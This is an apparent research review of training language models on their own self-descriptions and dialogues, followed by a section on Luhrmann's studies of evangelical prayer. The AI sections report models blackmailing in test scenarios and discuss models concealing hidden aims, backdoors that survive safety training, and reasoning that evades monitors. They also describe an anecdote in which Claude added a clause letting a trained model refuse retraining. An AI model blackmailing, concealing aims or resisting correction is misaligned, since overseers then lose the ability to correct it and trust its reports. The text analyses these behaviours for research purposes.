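Self-descriptions and conversations with a copy are both chats. Kutasov and colleagues found that chat is a poor format for teaching a model what its constitution contains. They generated documents in several styles, such as accounts of what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and reports of how Claude tends to behave. They turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. They then trained separate models on the two formats.

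The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pre-training and mainly learns from chat how to use them. A chat in which the assistant recites unfamiliar facts about itself could teach the model that the facts are true, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic. The thousands of biographies in Open Character Training have the same ambiguity, and some of their contents are made up.

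The documents were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values, which are closer to behaviour. So the case for documents is strong for teaching knowledge but much weaker for shaping character.

The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often, which suggests that they weren't just reciting it. But the models with better scores had often trained on more text, which could have improved recall and conduct separately.

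Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories in which an AI follows the constitution, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on about 14 million tokens of these stories clearly reduced misbehaviour. They tried fiction because they suspected that a model in the blackmail test treats the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

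Another set of about 12,000 stories described the AI's thoughts and feelings as it set healthy boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large, carefully built mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

The inner monologue is the part of the stories that most resembles self-dialogue, but nobody has shown that it caused the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well. They could test this by training on the same stories with the monologue replaced by more action.

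To see whether the gains would last, the researchers gave four versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning. One version had not been trained on the constitution documents. The other three had been trained on the documents and then on different chat data. For one of these three, the chat data consisted entirely of answers to users' questions about the model's values and beliefs. The benefits of the documents and the good chat data lasted, and further training added to them.

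The results on stories favour the persona selection model over the style account. Third-person fiction doesn't resemble an assistant's answers or an agent's decisions, so there is little style to copy. Something like an expectation about how an AI behaves must carry over instead.

### "Claude" and "you"

One finding from the same experiments fits this explanation poorly. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model was not fully attaching to the Claude persona. Adding chats in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution didn't close the gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

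A model can evidently learn a great deal about a character without speaking as that character, just as a person can describe a colleague's views in detail without sharing them. The persona selection model can explain this if the model is still uncertain whether the speaker is the Claude in the documents. In that case, more information about Claude won't be enough, and the training also has to establish who is speaking.

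Self-dialogue might help with this, because every sentence in it is in the first person. Hao and Ho trained on first-person replies and got large effects from a small amount of text. But they didn't compare these replies with third-person statements about a named model, and Anthropic's extra chat data failed to close the gap, which is a reason for caution. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same 1,200 facts, written in the first person for one copy and as statements about "Claude" or "Qwen" for the other, and compare the choices the two copies make.

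### Whether the model has to be the author

In nearly all of these experiments, another model wrote the text or a person wrote the constitution. Text written by the model itself could have an extra effect, and the main reason to expect one comes from work on subliminal learning.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe the set-up that Cloud and colleagues introduced. Researchers prompt or fine-tune a model, the teacher, to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any reply containing anything else. They train a student, which begins as a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists, and it starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

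Nothing in a list of numbers suggests a character who loves owls, so the student model is neither inferring a persona nor imitating a style. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the preference might still pass through faint associations of meaning, such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should have drowned out such associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The preference seems to pass through accidental quirks that the teacher's and student's weights share.

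Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found some such transfer, using small models, most with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students were more likely to name the target animal than any comparison student was, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared origin, but it is far stronger with one.

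A model that trains on its own self-descriptions almost fully meets this condition, since the writer and the student differ only in their prompts. Some of the trait could pass through word choices that no reader would notice, even in a conversation about a mundane topic. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also transfer during on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the text.

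It's unclear how much a hidden channel adds or what it carries. It may add very little, because the self-descriptions state the traits openly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies with owl-loving teachers can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. A student may name owls more often just because the concept comes up more easily, and a model trained on a loving persona's text might likewise mention love more often without being any kinder.

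Tang and colleagues also found that when they taught a teacher model its preference through documents, first-person statements produced a stronger preference than third-person ones, although less of the preference then passed to the student. This bears on the gap between "Claude" and "you", but these were tiny base models with no assistant persona, so it is only a hint that statements influence a model more when written in the first person.

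### When self-explanations follow behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied the link in the opposite direction, from behaviour to statements about oneself. In *Introspective Coupling*, they trained models to explain their own answers and found that the explanations kept up with changes in behaviour that the training data didn't contain.

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the line "Hint: A". The model answers A, but without the hint it would answer B. Guo and colleagues train it to state that removing the hint would change its answer to B. They take all such explanations from the model as it was before training, and reduce a loss with two parts:

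L = L_explanation + λ × D_KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) )

L_explanation is low when the model reproduces the recorded explanations. The other term, weighted by λ, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original model, p₀. The answers still drift somewhat. After training, the model might answer B with or without the hint, which would make the recorded explanation false.

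When its old and new behaviour required different explanations, Qwen3-8B usually gave the one that fitted its new behaviour. It did so 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% when judging people's conduct in personal stories, and 63% when explaining whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal. Changes to the model's internal activity that shifted its answers also shifted its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89. Its answers and explanations therefore seem to share much of the same computation.

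Self-description can thus be more than a style of talk, at least when it concerns specific answers. But character training needs the description to shape behaviour, and here the explanations followed the behaviour. Because the two share computation, training on descriptions could conceivably change behaviour too, but Guo and colleagues didn't set out to test that.

Without the term that held behaviour steady, the effect reversed, and the models explained their former selves better than their current ones. This fits the drift that Blandfort and Pawar saw in models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour. Explanations from a different model that behaved similarly also worked, so their accuracy mattered more than which model produced them.

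Biographies and diary entries don't obviously meet that standard. The model is given a list of desired traits when it writes them, and many of the claims, such as what legacy it hopes to leave, don't correspond to any behaviour that could make them true or false. Training on descriptions that the researchers had first checked against the model's actual answers might link statements and behaviour more closely. The same experiment could compare accurate descriptions by the model itself with equally accurate ones by another model.

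## How training on self-generated text goes wrong

Accurate self-descriptions can still make poor training text, for instance if thousands of them are nearly alike. Training a model on its own words also feeds back whatever habits, errors or hidden aims went into them. Researchers have measured some of these problems, but others are still untested arguments.

### Loss of variety

A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the developer chooses how to sample from them. For the biographies and the conversations with a copy, Maiya and colleagues used a temperature T of 0.7, which changes each probability p_i to:

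q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, while a lower one makes likely tokens even more likely. The sampling also used a cut-off of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. Settings like these are common because they remove odd word choices, but they also make the text less varied.

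Suppose the nonchalant assistant invents a backstory, and treat the choice of setting as a single token. The numbers are invented.

| | Beach | Mountain cabin | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training text from the first round | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Training text from a second round | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The city disappears in the second round because the beach and the cabin together now make up more than 95%. A real model wouldn't copy its training text this exactly, and Maiya and colleagues ran only one round. But one round can lose rare material even without these settings. A backstory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each answer has a 37% chance of being absent from all 1,000 answers.

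Conversations between copies seem to cause less of this problem. Maiya and colleagues report that adding these more varied transcripts improved the fine-tuned model's output and made its collapse into repetitive text less severe, though they give no figures. This is probably because all 10,000 self-descriptions answer the same ten prompts, and a biography has to cover much the same beliefs and values every time. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a small early difference can lead the copies to another subject.

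The easiest remedy is to replace the ten prompts behind five-sixths of the introspection texts with several hundred new ones, which would take very little work. Mixing in text from people or other models should also help, since it adds back material that the model rarely produces. Raising the temperature to 1 would avoid the narrowing in the table, but a small model might then write more nonsense. Maiya and colleagues don't compare any of these options.

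### Copies that drift towards a typical ending

A conversation can also lose its variety if it goes on too long. In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other kept falling into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that this happened in more than 90% of the conversations. The copies began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other, and ended by exchanging symbols and a very small set of words.

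One explanation, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would grow 2.6-fold over ten replies and 6.7-fold over twenty.

Maiya and colleagues took their instruction that the copies "have complete freedom" from bliss-attractors, a public project by Tomek Korbak. That may help explain why conversations of more than ten turns often became too esoteric to use.

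Ko and Geiping looked for typical endings in other models. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for a statement and the other against it. In some debates, both sides were copies of the same model. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for that topic so that the result reflected the model more than the subject. In debates between copies, different models' replies started with roughly similar numbers, but each model's replies then moved towards values distinctive to that model.

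To measure how distinct these regions were, Ko and Geiping calculated a separation score for each model A:

S(A) = min_B d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) measures the spread of A's final replies as their average squared distance from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of another model B. The score uses the closest B. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

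That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2.

Other results are better evidence. The copies returned to similar regions when the researchers repeated some of the debates with different random seeds. The models also separated when both copies were neutral discussants, so the assigned sides didn't create the pattern. A judge model also found recognisable habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, with Qwen 3.5 next at 0.116. But in the neutral discussions, each model's stated opinion settled at its own level instead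 of becoming more and more extreme.

Ko and Geiping didn't train any models on these debates. If a developer did, the later turns would presumably strengthen habits the model already has, including any that don't fit the intended character. A Claude Haiku model trained this way might interrupt ordinary requests to comment on how the chat is going.

One possible remedy is to pair the model with a different model instead of its own copy. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model moved from its usual ending (0) towards its partner's (1). GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku 0.27. Across 17 pairs, the two models' final replies were 24% closer together than the endings each reached with its own copy. The replies also moved a long way in directions that neither model took with its own copy, so mixing models does more than average them. However, models also picked up habits from their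 partners. Those paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation, and those paired with GPT-4o mini flattered more.

Stopping early is simpler and keeps the text self-written, although ten turns may already be too many for some models. Ko and Geiping cite work by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. A developer could check for this drift by training one copy of a model on the first five turns of each conversation and another on the last five, then comparing their everyday answers.

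### Errors the model cannot see

When one model writes an answer, criticises it and ranks it against another, it uses the same knowledge each time. A mistake it doesn't recognise can therefore get through every step, and if the model favours answers that contain it, training on those answers can make the mistake more common.

Suppose a share p of a model's answers contain a certain error. The model writes two answers to each question, picks one, and trains on its choices until its new answers have the same error rate as the ones it picked. If s is the chance that it picks the flawed answer when only one is flawed, the new rate is:

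p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)s

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a particular error, and the model trains on the answer it picks from each pair it writes. If it can't detect the error, it picks the flawed answer half the time when only one of the two is flawed, and the error rate stays at 20%. If the error makes answers sound more confident and the model picks the flawed one 60% of the time, the rate rises to 23% after one round and 39% after five. A judge that picked the sound answer 60% of the time would cut the rate to 17% in the first round. So a judge can help without being very good, as long as it is right about that particular error more often than it is wrong.

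Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is a related problem. A model might choose its own answers because they are better, so a test for self-preference needs an outside standard. For example, human raters and the model could compare the same answers without knowing who wrote them. If the raters chose the model's answers 50% of the time and the model chose them 60% of the time, the extra ten percentage points would be self-preference. Maiya and colleagues didn't run such a test on GLM, the model they used to score coherence.

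People reading the training text might not catch the errors either. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways, such as making it resist being shut down. They found 6,575 sets, most with about 150 examples. In a test on 64 sets, machine learning researchers correctly predicted which behaviour a set would cause 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading model was right 86% of the time.

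Ye and colleagues deliberately selected data whose effects were hard to predict, so people should be better at predicting the effects of ordinary training text. But unexpected effects also occur by accident. Anthropic discovered only after release that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made it less honest. Few people would have expected the link between sarcasm and misalignment from reading the constitution, either.

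The 86% is encouraging because it suggests that models can help screen training text. But Ye and colleagues didn't test whether a model can screen its own text, and larger models weren't reliably better at screening.

The search method does include a useful safeguard. A small Gemma model judged candidates during the search, then larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were not used in the search scored the results. A long search against one judge will eventually find text that scores well only because of flaws in that judge. A developer using self-dialogue could likewise have a model from a different family do the final check, with people rating a sample. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because two families trained on much the same web text may still share some flaws.

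A model that writes training text can also add its own values without being asked. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare synthetic documents about an AI that accepts correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The same method had taught the trained model other unintuitive beliefs, but it never consented to objectionable retraining, however much of the text it was trained on. When Lundqvist asked why, Claude eventually said it had added the exception.

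This is one user's anecdote, and the model might have refused retraining even without the exception. Still, the exception was a single clause in the instructions for generating the documents, and it could have affected every document made from them. Checking those instructions line by line is much easier than reading thousands of documents.

### Rehearsed cover

More worryingly, a model might hide its aims, behaving well during training to avoid being changed. Some researchers argue that training such a model on its own text could make the problem worse.

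The argument is that when a model with hidden aims writes a warm essay about honesty, those aims help produce the essay. Training the model on the essay makes it more likely to write it again, and so strengthens the whole process by which the hidden aims produce good-sounding text. The essay would look perfect to any reader, yet the model would be practicing how to hide its aims. If a different model had written the essay, different internal processes would have produced it. Learning to reproduce it might then rely less on the trained model's hidden aims, which could weaken as training went on.

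The reply is that the same process protects good values. If a model writes about honesty because it is disposed to be honest, training on its own essay strengthens the link between that disposition and what it writes, too. Another model's essay might teach it to write the same words for other reasons, or pass on the other model's faults. On this view, while a model's motives are in doubt, a developer should train it on another model's text, and switch to its own text once its motives are sound.

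Both sides assume that training a model on its own writing preserves whatever character it already has, so the difficulty is knowing what that character is. Reading the essays can't tell us, because an honest model and a deceptive one could write the same words.

Nobody appears to have tested either claim directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Research on subliminal learning gives some support to the assumption behind both claims. In one experiment, a model trained on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model came to prefer owls too, and such traits pass far more easily when the two are the same model. But a preference for an animal is much simpler than a plan to deceive. The claim that hidden aims would fade is also doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training, so training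 on text that merely leaves a hidden aim unused may not remove it either.

Researchers could test the argument on models with deliberately implanted secrets. According to Ye and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues have built a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. Researchers could train one copy of such a model on its own self-descriptions, a second on those of an otherwise identical model without the secret, and a third on those of a model from another family. If the first copy kept its secret more firmly than the others, that would support the argument. Repeating the comparison with a well-behaved model, then trying to corrupt each copy, would test the reply. A negative result would be less informative than a positive one, because a model with an implanted secret may not behave like one that developed hidden aims by itself.

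Developers also have to decide whether to train the private reasoning that comes before an answer. If training rewards reasoning that sounds in character, a model might learn to leave its bad reasons out. It is fine for a model to consider doing something for a bad reason, reject the idea and do something else, but much worse for it to notice that the reason is unacceptable and find a nicer one for doing the same thing. Feedback that penalises any mention of the bad reason would discourage both and make the second harder to spot.

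The private reasoning of the newest models is already becoming less useful as a check. Anthropic's interpretability team notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more work into monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. This seems the most promising remedy for hidden aims because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. However, it would have to work on a model that had practised sounding good.

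### Character that stays in a narrow setting

The character may also appear only in situations like those in the training text. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment deserves some weight because the team can study both the training and the models from the inside, though it is a general one and not the result of one experiment. It also fits the gap between what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think in models trained on the constitution.

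The effects of training can extend more widely, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the results to try again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

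These problems were unusually suitable for agents because they all already had public tests whose scores an agent could try to improve. There is no comparable test for thoughtfulness or a sense of proportion. But the agents had to do well on several benchmarks at once while keeping the model's general ability, so a trick that worked on only one benchmark was less likely to succeed. Character training could also use several tests, for example by choosing between versions of a constitution according to how the resulting models behave in unrelated settings.

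Long working sessions are an obvious setting to include. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming, in which people worked with an AI agent for up to 2,484 turns. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

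On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Most of the change had often appeared by the earliest point measured, and it didn't keep growing as the session went on. Coding tools periodically summarise a long session to save space, but this didn't reliably undo the change. One model said it had no preference between programming languages after the filler, but chose Python after the real session.

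This counts as drift only if the developer wants a character with no preferences. Anthropic decided against training Claude to claim that it has no opinions, so some of these lower scores may come from the model being more candid. Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in manner, without assuming that any inner persona has changed. The judge was also a Claude model, and its agreement with other judges was only moderate, although simple counts of hedging and expressive phrases showed the same broad shift.

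Some practical effects are harder to dismiss. In chats without tools, the earlier session made models more likely to ignore instructions such as "give one command and nothing else", and it made their answers longer. But when the models continued the same programming task, they used their tools more accurately after the real session, probably because the details of the work were still in their context.

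Ding and colleagues found that a short reminder of the assistant's role, with an example of the expected kind of answer, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tested. Their tests with placebo messages suggested that any such interruption may reset the model's manner. The reminder is therefore a convenient fix for tone, but these results provide little evidence about whether the model's values had changed during the session or came back afterwards.

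The same test would suit the open models that Maiya and colleagues trained on self-dialogue. Their training text contains no long tasks with tools. If the nonchalant assistant lost its nonchalance after an hour of debugging, the natural next step would be to add working sessions to its training text. The questions asked after the session should also cover choices, such as whether to admit to a mistake in the code, because a model's behavior can change even when its catchphrases don't.

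## How prayer practice changes which thoughts feel like one's own

With people, too, it can be hard to tell a deep change from a new way of talking. Members of some evangelical churches say that God answers when they pray. Prayer may have changed what goes on in their minds, or they may have picked up the phrases that other members use. Tanya Luhrmann, who began fieldwork in such churches in 2004, investigated this by watching how newcomers learned to pray and later by running a randomised trial.

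### Learning to hear God

Luhrmann worked mainly with the Vineyard, a group of more than 600 American churches whose members are largely white and middle-class. They expect God to talk back, usually inside their minds. In Big Questions Online's *What Happens When We Pray?*, Luhrmann recalls that newcomers at first said God didn't talk to them. Some months later, they would sometimes say they could recognise God's voice as they recognised their mother's on the phone.

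In the meantime, congregants had practised praying by holding daydream-like conversations in their heads. The church encouraged them to act as if God were present, for instance by going for a walk with God or asking God which shirt to wear. *Visions For All* (Bower, 2012) describes a young woman, given the name Hannah, who had "date nights" with God, when she would buy a sandwich, find a secluded bench and imagine God sitting next to her. Talking about trivial things helped people trust the conversation when it turned to something serious. Members also spoke on God's behalf, praying aloud for one another in words they felt God was giving them.

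Luhrmann calls this kind of practice inner sense cultivation, because people repeatedly attend to imagined sights, sounds and conversations. *Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* (Luhrmann and Morgain, 2012) traces the practice from medieval Christianity through the Spiritual Exercises of Ignatius Loyola to a modern bestseller that tells readers to smell the sea and taste the salt in the air. People in another Christian tradition do nearly the opposite and try to quiet their minds, often by returning to a single word such as "peace".

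The congregants knew they were using their imagination. Hannah described God as "some real but not real figure outside of my own self". They had to learn which parts of an imagined conversation to attribute to God.

### Telling God's thoughts from one's own

Congregants call this skill discernment. They look for a thought that:

- comes suddenly, without anything leading up to it
- feels like "not me", because the person wasn't already thinking about the subject
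- seems stronger or louder than the thoughts around it
- fits the Bible and what a good God would say
- brings a sense of peace.

One woman told Luhrmann and Morgain's interviewer that she was shopping when she suddenly thought she should send her aunt a card. She believed the thought came from God because, she said, "I didn't gear it up or anything."

The last two criteria limit which thoughts people can attribute to God. A cruel thought fails them however suddenly it arrives. People also take more care when more is at stake. In *Learning to discern the voices of gods, spirits, tulpas and the dead*, Luhrmann, Alderson-Day and colleagues quote a pastor's advice that someone who hears God say to be calm can accept it, but someone told to quit a job and move across the country should pray about it with other church members first. These checks can still fail. Some evangelical leaders heard God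 say that Donald Trump would win the 2020 election. When he lost, some concluded that they had misheard, while others insisted that the result was fraudulent.

A sudden thought is weak evidence of an outside speaker, because ordinary thoughts also arrive uninvited. *Porosity Is the Heart of Religion* (Luhrmann and Weisman, 2022) points out that people can't stop worrying at will or obey an instruction not to think of a pink elephant. So a newcomer could start to hear from God without having any new kind of thought, just by noticing uninvited thoughts and attributing some of them to God.

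Luhrmann suspected that prayer did more than this. Some congregants said their mental images had grown sharper, and those who had practised most reported the most intense experiences. But those people might have had vivid imaginations to begin with, and only a trial could separate the effects of practice and talent.

### A month of imaginative prayer

Luhrmann and Morgain recruited 104 people, mostly through notices in the bulletins of four churches on the San Francisco Peninsula. Their average age was 44, and 81 were women. Two-thirds prayed for 15 minutes a day or less. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a history of psychotic illness, then randomly assigned 56 people to imaginative prayer and 48 to lectures on the Gospels. They gave everyone an iPod and asked them to listen for 30 minutes a day, six days a week, for four weeks. They also checked the play counts and collected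 daily comment sheets.

The prayer recordings played a Bible passage over background music, then repeated it with instructions to imagine the scene with all the senses. For the 23rd Psalm, which begins "The Lord is my shepherd", listeners imagined following the shepherd, noticing how he walked, feeling the breeze and smelling the grass. During some pauses they had time to talk with him, and during others they remembered a moment from their past and imagined Jesus there to comfort them.

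The other group heard academic lectures about how each Gospel portrays Jesus and when and why its author wrote it. The researchers described the study as a test of three spiritual disciplines so that these people wouldn't guess they were the comparison group. The third discipline was quiet, single-word prayer, but only 15 people did it, and the researchers left them out of the statistical analysis.

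An interviewer questioned each person before and after the month, for two to four hours in total. The table shows how the answers differed.

| What people reported for the month | Imaginative prayer compared with lectures |
|---|---|
| Sharper or different mental images | More often |
| Feelings or physical sensations from God | More often |
| Clear, meaningful images from God | More often |
| God almost tangibly present | More often (18 clear cases across both groups) |
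| Intense emotion linked to God | 10 clear cases, against 2 |
| God seeming more like a person | 39 of 53 people, against 17 of 48 |
| Hearing from God at all | No difference (almost everyone did) |
| Hearing from God through circumstances | No difference (almost everyone did) |
| Receiving thoughts from God | No difference (79% overall) |
| God speaking through scripture | Less often |
| Fleeting false glimpses, such as taking a parking meter for a person | 8 people, against 9 |

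The prayer group also did better on two computer tasks, one that involved spotting letters as they flashed past and one that required mental images. These results are the best evidence in the trial that the month of prayer changed more than people's vocabulary, because a person can't get better at spotting letters just by learning how churchgoers talk.

Unusual sensory experiences, such as hearing a voice or seeing a vision, were also generally more common in the prayer group. But when the researchers counted only the experiences that people found meaningful, the difference became statistically significant only after they adjusted for how often each person had had such experiences before. A month after the trial ended, people in the prayer group were still more likely to say that the practice had changed their faith and their sense of God.

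After a month of imagining conversations with Jesus, people were no more likely to say that God had put thoughts in their minds than people who had listened to lectures. This result bears most directly on whether practice changes which thoughts feel like one's own. Bower writes that many congregants reported hearing God's voice for the first time after a month of such prayer. Some may have, but the trial gives little reason to think the prayer was the cause, since the two groups didn't differ in whether they heard from God.

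Almost everyone in both groups heard from God, so prayer could hardly have raised that figure. This explanation works less well for thoughts, because 18% of people received none during the month and only 20% received them daily. A more likely reason is that the participants had learned discernment at church long before the trial. The recordings trained their imagination but didn't teach them a new way to sort their thoughts.

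Researchers could test this with newcomers who don't yet hear from God. They could teach one group the criteria for discernment, give a second group the imaginative exercises, and give a third group both. If discernment causes most of the change, the first group should begin to report thoughts from God even if their mental images stay as faint as before.

### How much the trial can show

The participants were believers who had answered an advertisement for people "interested in spiritual transformation". They wanted to change and already thought God could speak to them. The same recordings might do nothing for an atheist or for a believer who finds this kind of prayer silly.

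The questions may also have influenced the answers. Before the month began, the interviewer asked in detail about voices, visions and God's presence, and Luhrmann and Morgain acknowledge that this primed people to watch for such experiences. Both groups heard the same questions, so priming alone can't explain the differences between them. But the prayer group then spent a month listening to recorded instructions to see, hear and feel. When the interviewer asked whether their mental images had become sharper, they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

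The result about God seeming like a person has the same problem, because the recordings had people walk and talk with Jesus. But the comparison is somewhat fairer than it looks, because the lectures also emphasised Jesus's human side, including his pain and friendships.

Morgain, who did most of the coding of the interviews, knew which group people were in because they talked about what they had been doing. Luhrmann checked the codes without knowing the groups, but she had designed the study and made the prayer recordings. Three other people coded the unusual sensory experiences, also without knowing the groups, so those results are less open to bias. The researchers also compared the groups on more than 20 questions, and at the usual threshold for significance, about one in 20 would show a difference by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, especially the gap between 39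 of 53 and 17 of 48, but it could account for some of the smaller differences.

Even if the effects are real, imagination may not have caused all of them. The prayer recordings involved music, closed eyes, personal memories and a comforting companion, and the lectures involved none of these. People might feel closer to God after a month of being comforted, even if their mental images were faint. A better comparison would keep the music and the comforting memories but leave out the instructions to imagine sights, sounds and smells.

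No other research group appears to have repeated the trial. The trial gives fairly good evidence that imaginative prayer makes inner experience more vivid for willing believers, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Why an imagined conversation might feel real

Luhrmann and Morgain base their explanation on reality monitoring, a theory from the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues. It is about how people decide whether they are remembering a real event or one they imagined. One clue is sensory detail. Someone who can recall the light in the room during a conversation with a colleague is more likely to conclude that the conversation happened.

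Imaginative prayer adds this kind of detail to imagined events. A person who imagines having coffee with God may later remember the bitter smell. The memory then resembles that of a real meeting, and the person is a little more likely to treat it as one. Practice also makes religious scenes come to mind more easily, so a half-heard noise is more likely to sound like God than like a neighbour's radio. The psychologist Richard Bentall and colleagues similarly explain hallucinations as thoughts that people mistake for perceptions, and add that fear, darkness and expectation make the mistake more likely.

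This fits the reports of sharper images and a stronger sense of presence. But Luhrmann (2017), in *Knowing God*, describes the effect of sensory detail on such judgements as small. Luhrmann and Morgain also don't report directly testing whether prayer made people worse at telling imagined events from real ones. In a simple test before and after the month, participants could look at pictures of some objects, imagine others, and later try to remember which they had seen.

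The theory also leaves out how congregants decide whose thought it was, which is a different judgement from whether a voice was real or imagined. The woman who thought of sending a card knew that the words were inside her head, and credited them to God because she hadn't been thinking about her aunt. Sensory detail had little to do with her decision. If the two judgements are largely separate, that could explain why a month of vivid imagining in the trial made God's presence feel more real without increasing the number of thoughts that people credited to God.

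### People who are easily absorbed

Some congregants prayed for years and heard very little. Luhrmann attributes this partly to differences in absorption, a person's tendency to become immersed in what they imagine or perceive. The usual measure, the Tellegen Absorption Scale, has 34 statements, such as "I like to watch cloud shapes change in the sky".

In an earlier study of 28 Vineyard members, Luhrmann and two colleagues found that absorption scores were unrelated to how long people prayed each day, but high scorers were more likely to experience God as someone they could laugh with or get angry at. Bower reports that one person who agreed with nearly every statement on the scale said its creator "lived inside my head", and another wrote "There are such people?" beside one statement.

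In the trial, the two groups had similar absorption scores at the start, and absorption didn't explain why the prayer group came to experience God more as a person. Talent and practice therefore both seem to matter. It is less clear whether practice can increase the talent. Bower wrote that it can, but ten years later Luhrmann and Weisman said the question needed more work. *Immersion, Absorption, and Spiritual Experience* cites a study in which meditators averaged 23 on absorption and non-meditators averaged 18. Meditation might raise absorption, or easily absorbed people might be more likely to take up meditation.

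The link between absorption and hearing God also arises partly because the absorption scale covers similar experiences. People score higher on it if they say they often sense someone's presence before seeing them, or sometimes "step outside" their usual selves. Someone who says yes to these and then reports feeling God's presence has, to some extent, answered the same question twice. Repeating the analysis without such items would show how much of the link remains.

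People high in absorption also tend to be more suggestible and more prone to hallucinate, according to the review *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience*. Suggestible people might respond more strongly both to the recordings and to an interviewer's leading questions.

Luhrmann's critics disagree with her most about hallucinations. She regards the voices that congregants hear as healthy because they are rare, brief and usually comforting. The psychiatrist Iris Sommer accepts this for people who rarely hear voices, but not for those who hear them often. Bower describes a Vineyard member, Jane, who heard God constantly, had a good job and was well respected at church. Luhrmann considers her well, while Sommer thinks she has a decent chance of eventually developing psychosis. Sommer's team compared 111 healthy people who hallucinated at least once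 a month with 118 patients who had schizophrenia or related disorders. Both groups described their voices as equally loud and vivid, but the healthy people mostly heard pleasant or neutral things, while the patients heard insults and commands to kill themselves.

This dispute affects the fieldwork more than the trial, which excluded people with a history of psychosis. Jane had heard "a little voice" as a child, long before she joined an evangelical church. The church gave that voice an identity and perhaps a kinder tone, but practice didn't create it. A study of people skilled at prayer will overestimate the effect of training if it includes several people like Jane.

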